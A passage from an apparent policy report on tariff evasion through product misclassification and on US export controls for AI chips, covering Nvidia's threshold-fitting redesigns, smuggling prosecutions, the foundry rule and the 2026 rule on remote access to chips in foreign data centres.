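- Its marketing, expected use and design goals, which counted heavily against Ford. Ford advertised the vans as cargo vans, and before it built them it had signed a contract to have every second-row seat thrown away.

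The judges said they were still classifying the van in its condition on arrival, and that Ford's plans mattered because this heading depends on purpose. They called the case one of the "very limited circumstances" in which intended use matters for a heading that names a product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) and the National Association of Manufacturers supported a rehearing, arguing that the decision made duties uncertain, but the court refused in October 2019.

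In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle a U.S. customs penalty case over hundreds of thousands of vans imported between 2009 and 2013. The settlement also covered allegations that Ford had understated the value of some of the vans (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*). The government called the vans' seats a sham. Ford denied liability, and no court decided whether it was liable for a penalty, according to The Financial Express' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024).

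After the Ford decision, an importer's plans to change a product after import matter more under some headings than others. The heading for teaching models, like the one in Ford, depends on design, so a company that temporarily locked a humanoid's other functions to get the duty-free rate would probably lose, as Ford did. It is less clear whether such plans matter for drones "for remote-controlled flight only", but an American court might well consider a manufacturer's plan to add a return-to-home function after import.

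The chip tariff's bands depend on numbers, so purpose matters much less. An importer who used software to slow an H200 until it cleared customs would still have to declare the highest speed in Nvidia's published material. A chip permanently slowed by its maker is a different product, and Nvidia has designed several such chips to stay below export thresholds.

### Misdescribing the product

An importer can misdescribe a product instead of changing it. Nobody records how often this happens, but the exporting and importing countries usually both record the shipment, and usually only the importer has a reason to lie about a taxed product. If the importing country records less trade in the product than the exporting country does, and the gap grows with the tax, evasion is a likely explanation.

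Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used this idea to study trade between Hong Kong and mainland China in 1998. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2004. For each six-digit product, they compared the exports that Hong Kong recorded with the imports that China recorded:

gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

They then compared the gap with China's tax on each product, meaning the tariff plus value-added tax. Across 1,663 products, the gap was about 3 percent larger for each additional percentage point of tax. On this estimate, if China recorded all of a product taxed at 30 percent, it would record only about $75 of every $100 of a product taxed at 40 percent.

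The estimate implies that raising the tax rate by one point would slightly reduce China's revenue. The average rate was 36 percent, so the increase would raise it by about 2.8 percent but cut recorded imports by about 3 percent.

To test whether importers were shifting goods between codes, Fisman and Wei also looked at the average tax on the other products in the same four-digit heading. A product's gap was larger when those other products had lower taxes, as expected if importers were mislabelling goods.

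| What the gap measures | Effect of the product's own tax, neighbours ignored | Own tax, neighbours included | Neighbours' tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | About 3 | 5.3 to 8.3 | −3 to −4.6 |
| Quantity | No clear effect | Positive | Negative, about the same size |

The quantity results are the best evidence of mislabelling. Fisman and Wei found a link between higher taxes and shortfalls in the quantities China recorded, but only when they accounted for the tax on similar goods. If importers had simply left goods off the papers, that link would have appeared without this adjustment. Importers seem to have declared the goods as something else. The gap in value was larger than mislabelling alone could explain, so importers also understated prices.

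Furniture is a simpler example. In 1996 China's highest and lowest taxes within a furniture heading differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed products than for the least taxed. In 1997 China taxed all furniture at the same rate, and the 64 percent difference fell to about 3 percent.

The data are imperfect because most of the goods that Hong Kong sent to China came from somewhere else, and Chinese officials sometimes recorded them as Hong Kong's own. On average, China even recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded in direct exports to China. Fisman and Wei argued that this misrecording shouldn't vary with the tax, because the same rate applied whatever a product's origin. That is plausible, and the result hardly changed when they excluded products with more re-exports, but the tax explained only a small part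 of the variation between products.

### Later tests

*Containing Tariff Evasion* (Anne, Chalendard and colleagues, 2023) gives the best reason for caution about treating misclassification as evasion. It matched French and Malagasy customs records by container number for shipments from France to Madagascar. The two sides listed the same set of products for only half of the containers. Most of the mismatches didn't change the tariff rate, though, and in more than two-fifths of containers the discrepancy in value raised the importer's bill, so many of the errors were evidently unintentional.

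Evasion was still costly. Anne and colleagues estimated that Madagascar would have collected 24 percent more tariff revenue if importers' declarations had matched those of the French exporters. Misclassification accounted for about a third of the loss and undervaluation for the rest. Five importers caused three-quarters of the loss. A gap in national statistics can therefore reveal a real problem but mislead readers about how many importers are cheating.

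Bibler, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tax-Dependent Compliance*, tested the relationship between tariffs and compliance without comparing two sets of records. They studied the tariffs that six economies, including China and the European Union, imposed on American goods in the 2018 trade war. They used changes in fuel costs to estimate how strongly foreign buyers respond to price, then compared that with how buyers responded when the tariffs rose. Purchases fell by less than they would have if buyers had paid the tariffs in full, so buyers must have been paying less than the official rate.

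Bibler and colleagues estimate that buyers bore about 78 percent of the official tariff before the trade war and 53 percent after it. Each additional point of tariff was associated with 3 to 9 percent more non-payment, a range that includes the Hong Kong estimate of 3 percent. The two results agree only roughly, because Bibler and colleagues also counted legal ways of avoiding duty, such as refunds on re-exported goods.

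Hunter Clark and Anna Wong compared American and Chinese trade records after the 2018 tariffs and found that American importers were underreporting goods from China. The United States lost about $10 billion in tariff revenue to this underreporting, according to a law firm's summary, *NY Fed Finds Apparent Narrowing of US China Trade Deficit*. Some of the gap between the two countries' records arose because new Chinese tax incentives gave exporters a reason to report more.

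### Misdescribed AI hardware

Export controls can create a stronger motive to lie than tariffs do, because an exporter who misdescribes a banned product can make a sale that the law would otherwise prevent, while an importer who misdescribes a taxed one saves only the tariff.

In October 2025 a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court papers unsealed that December, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs using falsified shipping papers. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company, and that the export papers misclassified the goods.

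In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with diverting servers containing controlled Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The alleged lies were mostly about the customer, but prosecutors also alleged that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find.

H200 boards and servers share customs codes with ordinary computer equipment, so an exporter can declare the correct code and still hide the chip, using a false description or export control number that is consistent with that code. It is hard to say how much the shared codes helped exporters do this.

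Fisman and Wei's comparison also fails when products share a code. Suppose a dealer in Malaysia sends $10 million of accelerators to China and both sides call them ordinary computer parts. Both countries would record $10 million under 8473.30, so there would be no gap. A separate code for accelerators, which some analysts favour, could produce a gap if only one side reported honestly. Smugglers could respond by using a neighbouring code, as Chinese importers apparently did, but an inspector who opened the box could prove that the code was false. A separate code would have done little in the Manhattan case, because the alleged deception was mainly about the servers' destination.

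Other proposals rely less on paperwork. In 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a registry of AI chips and random inspections to check that buyers still had them. In 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring location verification on controlled chips. A dummy server might fool an inspector who only counts machines, but it would be much less likely to fool one who had to match each chip to a registry entry.

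## What happened at the lines drawn by AI chip export controls?

The United States tightened its export limits on AI chips in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, and each time Nvidia had a new chip just below the limit within months. The first limit measured computing speed and how fast chips exchange data. Officials later added computing speed per square millimetre of silicon, and then memory speed, because each new chip was strong in something the previous limit had ignored. Chinese buyers still got worse chips than they would otherwise have bought, though how much worse depended on whether they wanted to train AI models or run them.

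### October 2022: speed and connections

The first version of ECCN 3A090 took effect on October 21, 2022. Under the text in the Federal Register, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its inputs and outputs except those to working memory.
- Its computing speed came to 4,800 or more, on a measure that BIS later refined into total processing performance (TPP).

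As under the later chip tariff, the manufacturer's highest published figures counted. BIS said it would presumptively refuse most licences.

The two conditions together describe what training a large model requires. Engineers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of chips that must exchange results at every step, so a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. But the control did not cover a chip that fell short of either condition, however far it exceeded the other.

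Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections, and in 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

| Chip | Speed measure | Connections to other GPUs (GB/s) | Licence for China in early 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

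The H800's link to its host server also counts, but it adds only about 128 gigabytes per second, for a total of 528. The H800 therefore needed no licence, even though its processing speed was more than three times the threshold.

The drafters had anticipated software locks that a buyer could undo, so the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate. Nvidia said that buyers could not program the A800 to go faster. In customs terms, its lower transfer rate was a real change to the product, like darkening sugar during boiling.

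### October 2023: performance density

BIS rewrote the test a year later, because it had learned that other chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new version, also in the Federal Register, dropped the connection speed and added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only silicon made with advanced transistors counts towards the area. A chip now falls under 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

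| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density test stops buyers from avoiding the speed limit by using more, smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but four of them would equal an H100. Each would also have the H100's density of about 19, so the second row would cover it.

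BIS also responded to 78 topics raised in public comments, and its replies show how hard such a rule is to write. One commenter noted that the 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining them, which is why BIS replaced the measure with TPP. Another asked how to calculate the connection speed. BIS replied that it was keeping that parameter, but the new thresholds don't include it, so the reply looks left over from an earlier draft.

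In a third exchange, a commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian computers that contain only one controlled chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then ship the chips by building them into larger products. But it also explained that ECCN 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers. A DNA-sequencing machine is not one, so exporters should classify it without regard to the chip inside. Customs officers reach much the same result under their note on machines with a specific function.

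The 2023 rule then sorted chips by their market. Data-centre chips covered by 3A090.a needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for China. For data-centre chips covered by 3A090.b, exporters could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection. Chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800, and exporters could use the notification route for those at 4,800 or above.

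### The H20 under the new test

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its die is the same size as the H100's, but it lacks most of the H100's computing power.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |

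The H20's TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 in the third row of the thresholds. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, below the 3.2 in the fourth row. It therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

Under the density test, Nvidia benefited from using more silicon than the chip needed. If it had put the same computing power on any die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have been in 3A090.b.

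The table also shows that the H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's. Neither version of the test measured memory speed, and the 2022 version expressly excluded memory from the transfer rate.

Memory speed matters because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each one. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the model once. The calculation for one token takes about 140 billion operations, which the H20 finishes in about half a millisecond. The chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and most of the H100's extra computing power would sit idle.

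That changes when many people use the chip at once, because the chip reads the model once for all of them but calculates separately for each. The figures below assume that reading and calculating overlap, so the slower of the two determines the speed.

| Users served together | H100, tokens per second for each | H20, tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 100 | 48 | 21 |

The H20 is about 19 percent faster than the H100 for one user but less than half as fast for a hundred. These are theoretical limits that ignore the memory each conversation takes up, and counting it would favour the H20. The H20 is also slower at reading long prompts, because a chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together, which makes computing speed the constraint rather than memory. An 8,000-token prompt would take 3.8 seconds on the H20 and 0.6 on the H100. Computing speed also matters most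 in training, and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast by that measure.

The H20 was therefore poor for training models, the main target of the 2023 rule, but good for running them, at least for operators who wanted quick answers for a few users at a time.

### A gaming card above the line

The same rule caught the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia sells to gamers. Its TPP of about 5,285 was above the 4,800 limit for the exemption for chips not meant for data centres. Exporters had to at least notify BIS before sending one to China.

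Nvidia responded in December 2023 with the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market. It has a TPP of about 4,707 and 11 percent fewer processing cores than the original, but sold for the same price. The change gave gamers slightly less for their money and did little to limit China's military.

BIS had included the exemption so that the rule would not "increasingly control" chips outside data centres as they got faster, but a fixed limit can't prevent that for long. The RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, which is over the limit. The Power Mac also exceeded a fixed limit in 1999, although officials had already scheduled a higher one by then.

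The gaming exemption also covers powerful chips below the line. The RTX 4090 D has a density of 7.7 and twice the TPP of the H20. If Nvidia had marketed the same chip for data centres, it would have been in 3A090.a, and BIS would normally refuse a licence for it. The card's limits offer some justification for treating it differently, since it has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast link to other cards, which makes it awkward for large models. But the rule measures neither limit. It relies on what the chip is for, as customs does with teaching models and passenger vans, and the manufacturer has a good deal of control over how it markets a chip.

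### April 2025: a limit in a letter

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to an Nvidia securities filing. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The new test measured what the 2023 rule had missed, but BIS imposed it by letter instead of amending 3A090. A letter takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. Other companies could not look up the threshold, and "a combination" of two speeds is hard to apply without a formula.

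Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the letter arrived. It then recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. It could not realistically sell the chips elsewhere, because few buyers who could get an H100 would want an H20.

By September Nvidia had another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory. Reuters reported its bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under a limit of 1,400. BIS had never published that limit, but Nvidia had fitted a product to it within five months.

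The April restriction did not last. In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

### January 2026: licences for faster chips

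In January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy but not its definition of a controlled chip. It now reviews licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) describes the policy as covering "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", essentially the chips covered by that month's import tariff.

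The H200 is well below both ceilings, and Nvidia's B200 is above both. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,880, passes by 120 points.

In April 2025 the government stopped sales of a chip with a TPP of 2,368. Nine months later it was willing to consider sales of one with nearly seven times as much computing power and faster memory. The two decisions are difficult to reconcile as judgments of danger. The change reflected a different policy on selling to China, which President Trump had announced in December, and no technical finding could explain it.

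The ceilings have no density test. A chip made from half of a B200, with a TPP of 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, would fall below both ceilings despite having the same density as the B200, and a buyer could pair two of them. Two licence conditions partly make up for this. The chip must be on sale in the United States, so a model made only for China does not qualify. Shipments to China are also limited to half of the computing power that the manufacturer has shipped to American customers in that product. These conditions make it much less attractive to design a chip to fit under the ceilings, though a manufacturer could still sell the half-size chip in both countries.

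### Memory on its own

An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. HBM has only three major suppliers, two South Korean and one American. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the control list, and the rule reaches Korean factories because they use American technology. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the wider package aims to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

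The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 120 square millimetres, giving a density of 6.8. A graphics memory chip of the kind in the RTX 4090 moves 84 gigabytes per second from a 168-square-millimetre package, giving a density of 0.5. The gap is wide enough that small changes to a product won't move it across the line. The test also applies whether or not a stack follows the industry's HBM standard, so a supplier can't avoid the control by renaming the product.

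The paragraph does not cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, if the package's main function is processing. This is reasonable, because the rest of 3A090 already tests the processor. Without this exclusion, every accelerator would have needed a licence for its memory, including those BIS had decided to allow. The paragraph does cover memory attached to a chip that only controls the memory.

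In early 2025, the exclusion for packages whose main function was processing left a gap. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy six HBM3 stacks on their own, but not to buy them packaged with the processor in an H20. Later that year, the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged that some buyers were obtaining packages with a cheap processor and weak solder so that they could remove the memory and use it in Chinese accelerators. If that is right, the weak point was the main-function wording, because processing is only nominally the main function of a package built to be taken apart for its memory.

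The rule took effect on December 2, but BIS did not require compliance for certain items until December 31. A year earlier, BIS had defended acting without delay by arguing that Chinese buyers would use a waiting period to stockpile.

### Presumed to be an AI chip

All these tests depend on the exporter knowing what the chip can do, but a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, may not know. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC, the largest foundry, inside a Huawei accelerator, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. Another company had apparently placed the order as its own. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million such dies.

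In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with the foundry rule, which presumes that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a 3A090.a chip designed or marketed for data centres, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. The foundry or packaging company that wants to export the chip has to rebut the presumption, and the rule gave it three ways to do so.

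| Who vouches for the chip | What they attest | Open to designers from listed countries since November 19, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A designer that the United States has approved or authorised | TPP and density are below the 3A090.a limits | Yes |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and countries under an American arms embargo | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | No |
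| An approved packaging company | The same | No |

For the first route, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the designer has to supply a data sheet or a similar statement. The other two routes use transistor counts because a foundry can calculate them from the size of the die and the density of its own process, without having to trust the customer.

Transistor count is convenient, but it only roughly tracks the performance BIS wants to control. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. At the same ratio, a chip with 29 billion would have a TPP of about 5,700, above the 4,800 line. Such a chip is still controlled if anybody works out its real performance, but the foundry no longer has to assume that it is. The rule also catches laptop processors such as Apple's M3 Pro, released in 2023, which has 37 billion transistors. Apple has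 approved status, so the rule barely affects it, but a start-up with a similar chip would have to ask the government for permission or for approved status of its own.

In November 2026 BIS closed two of the three routes for many designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that designers can no longer rely on the transistor count if they or their ultimate parent company are in a country already listed as a concern, such as China or Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that would split a design into chips below the transistor limit and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

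BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mostly concerns computing power that customers use over a network. It also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to the five added countries, which it describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion, with an exception for companies with American parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that some of the changes were unexpected.

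The narrowing fits the evasion it describes, because a front company can shrink a chip more easily than it can get approval from Washington. But it also catches honest designers. Suppose a Singaporean company designs a phone chip with 10 billion transistors and has Samsung make it. Until November 18, Samsung or an approved packager could count the transistors and ship. Now the law presumes the chip is a data-centre accelerator unless its designer gains approved or authorised status, and facts about the chip can no longer overturn that presumption through the other two routes. Smaller designers had relied on those routes most, because they usually lacked approved status. 이 reports that the list of approved packagers has 24 companies, six of them Korean, and that the Korean industry worries about losing this business.

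### Did the redesigns defeat the controls?

Critics of the thresholds point out that Nvidia has adapted to new controls faster than BIS has updated them. Nvidia had the A800 ready about a month after the 2022 rule. Reports of the H20 appeared within weeks of the 2023 rule, and the RTX 6000D followed the April 2025 letter by five months. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and about 18 months to restrict the H20. A chip company will usually move faster than an agency that has to consult other departments and write a regulation.

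The critics' best example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that built a strong model with chips the 2022 rule let through. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in eight weeks (about 2.8 million GPU-hours), and V3 was close to the best American models when it appeared in December 2024. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, took 512 H800s and cost $294,000, not counting V3 itself.

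Defenders of the controls answer that every redesigned chip still put its buyers at a disadvantage. A 2025 DeepSeek paper on hardware describes the H800's slower connections as a constraint that shaped how the company built its systems. DeepSeek's engineers had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15 percent, to manage data traffic, though an H100 would have needed some units for the same job. The workaround also took scarce engineering skill that a company with unrestricted chips could have used elsewhere.

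The H20 lost much more performance, with a TPP only 15 percent of the H100's. The RTX 6000D seems to have lost too much. Reuters found in September 2025 that demand was weak and that some large Chinese companies had declined to order it. When it looked possible that China could buy the H200, Reuters reported Chinese orders for more than two million of them for 2026, with only about 700,000 in stock. Buyers may order more than they need when they expect a shortage, but companies content with the redesigned chips would hardly have rushed to order the unmodified H200.

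Evidence about chip supply also gives the defenders some support. The Chinese internet company Tencent said in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because of the limited availability of AI chips. Beijing's pressure not to buy the H20 was part of the reason, so the American rules don't fully explain the cut. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending his agency's policy, and some outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei still had dies that TSMC had made.

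The two sides draw their evidence from different kinds of work. On training, the defenders seem right to me about the H20 but only partly right about the H800, because good software could make up for much of the speed it lacked.

The critics have the better case on running models, because the H20 gave a single user faster answers than the H100 did. This advantage grew after BIS wrote the 2023 rule, though neither the chip nor the rule changed. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write thousands of tokens before they answer, so memory speed came to matter more.

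## Can an export rule cover computing power instead of hardware?

In 2024 a Chinese company needed a licence to buy Nvidia's H100, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse it. The same company could rent thousands of H100s in a Malaysian data centre, because limits on exporting a chip apply when somebody ships it, and a rental sends only the results to China. On November 19, 2026 BIS began limiting the computing power that foreign data centres may supply without a licence to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule still works through hardware, because the licence is required for sending or transferring chips to such a data centre. So it is awkward to apply to chips already installed, and it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

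### Why renting was legal

BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that no export occurred if a foreign customer used a program on an American server but couldn't download it.

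That reasoning suits an accounting program, because the customer never gets a copy, but it suits AI chips badly. A company wants a chip for its calculations, and it can get the same calculations by renting the chip. A company that trains a model on rented H100s in Malaysia can download the finished model and run it at home.

Rental became a large business. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026). Erich Grunewald, who helped propose the chip registry described earlier, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. His estimate combines smuggling with rentals, which were lawful at the time, so it doesn't show how much a rule on rentals alone could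 change.

### Did the buyer's parent company already matter?

A Chinese company could also try to buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS says this has needed a licence since November 2023, because the requirement covers any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer is.

By 2026 many people in the trade were no longer sure whether the parent-company test applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and moved the older requirements, including that test, into its new structure. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. Distributors then had to work out whether the announcement had also suspended the test.

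On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington, alleging that Chinese companies could now get the most advanced chips freely. Two days later, BIS published guidance confirming that the test still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

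BIS has the stronger legal argument, since an agency's announcement that it won't enforce a rule doesn't repeal earlier requirements. But BIS took just over a year to take this position, and Morrison Foerster says the validity of parts of the regulations was unclear during that time. A distributor that guessed wrong in 2025 could now be liable for every shipment it made.

### What the November rule requires

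The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips and servers if the sender knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China or Russia. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved.

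Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't claim ignorance by not asking. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The limit also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Singaporean reseller.

Several other provisions determine how far the control reaches:

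- **Linked data centers.** The 12,000,000 limit applies to one data centre or to several that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Changes of use.** If a data centre starts supplying too much computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **No minimum content.** For most destinations, American export rules normally ignore a foreign-made product if controlled American content is 25 percent of its value or less. That exemption does not apply here. A French supercomputer worth $40 million with $8 million of Nvidia chips inside is therefore covered.
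- **Recommender systems.** Commercial systems that choose products or posts for users are excluded, because BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat.

BIS will review licence applications case by case. Data centres already above the limit that want to continue must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or they will "face future export restrictions". The main penalty therefore seems to be losing access to new chips, perhaps because BIS had told the industry for years that renting was legal.

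The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, described earlier, applies whatever the chips are for. Its exemption for companies with American parents depends on the exporter filing monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption doesn't lift the limit on supplying Chinese customers.

| 1,000 H200s sent to | Customers | Licence needed? |
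|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank in Malaysia | None, own use | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia | American companies | No, if the exporter reports |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia | One Chinese AI company | Yes, because of the customer |
| A French cloud company in France | French companies | No |
| A French cloud company in France | One Chinese AI company | Yes, because of the customer |

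### How many chips is 12,000,000?

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is 757.95. A data centre can therefore supply at most 757 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,880 | 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

At 1.5 kilowatts each, 758 H200s need about 1.1 megawatts, roughly 1% of the 100 megawatts at which a site counts as a data centre under the January chip tariff.

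DeepSeek's training runs, described earlier, help show what the limit allows. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so the 2,048 H800s used to train V3 have a combined TPP of 32.4 million, and renting that many would now require a licence. Renting the 512 used for R1 would not, because their combined TPP is 8.1 million. A company could also repeat V3's training without exceeding the limit, because 757 H800s could supply the 2.8 million GPU-hours in 154 days.

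The limit does much more to stop a Chinese company from training a model as large as the biggest American ones. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the number BIS used in January 2025 to identify the most advanced models, would take 757 H200s more than four years at their peak 16-bit speed.

TPP is a rate, so the limit depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long they use them. A supplier needs a licence to rent out 1,000 H200s to one company for a day, which is 24,000 GPU-hours, but not to rent out 757 for a year, which is 6.6 million. A limit on GPU-hours would treat these two cases more sensibly, but the exporter would have to predict the customer's GPU-hours before shipping the chips.

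The limit also depends on the older definition of a controlled chip. The H20 falls just outside ECCN 3A090, so unless BIS changes that entry, a data centre in France could apparently install any number of H20s and let Chinese customers run models on them.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose a Shanghai company rents 500 H200s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they supply 15.8 million, so a licence is needed if the sites count as linked. According to Morrison Foerster, that depends on how the facilities work together, so shared ownership might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

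That makes sense for training, where the chips must constantly exchange results. A company that splits a training run between unconnected sites loses most of the benefit. It makes less sense for running a finished model, because each site can answer different users without being connected to the others. BIS wants to restrict both uses, but a company that only runs models can easily split its rentals between sites.

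The definition can also catch a data centre operator that has done nothing unusual. Suppose an operator has ten sites that back up one another's data, and each site rents 100 H200s to a different Chinese customer. The total of 1,000 chips exceeds the limit if regulators add the customers together. BIS's summary refers to supplying "companies" but its description of the control refers to "an entity", so whether regulators would add them together is a good question for the public comments. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider setting apart the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries.

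In the second case, a Chinese social media company rents 2,000 H200s in Thailand to recommend videos, which the exclusion allows. Six months later it uses them to train a language model. The chips stay in place, but American export law treats a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. This transfer needs a licence because the exclusion no longer applies and the chips total 31.7 million TPP.

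The legal answer is fairly clear, but enforcing the rule depends on someone noticing a violation. A cloud company normally knows how many chips a customer rents and how much power they use, but not what the customer is calculating. Uses can also overlap. Many recommendation systems now use language models to interpret posts, and a company could train a model for that purpose and then put it in a chatbot. The rule would be easier to enforce if operators had to get a declaration of use from each customer and check it against the chips' activity, although this would require closer monitoring than most customers would like.

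The third problem is that a change in a customer's ownership can trigger the licence requirement. Suppose a Singaporean games company rents 1,500 B200s in Sweden, and a Chinese company buys all of its shares. The games company's employees and computing work stay the same, but its ultimate parent is now in China. The Swedish data centre is supplying 54 million TPP to a company covered by the rule, so it needs a licence to continue. The 90-day period would not help, because it only applies to data centres that were supplying such companies before the rule was published.

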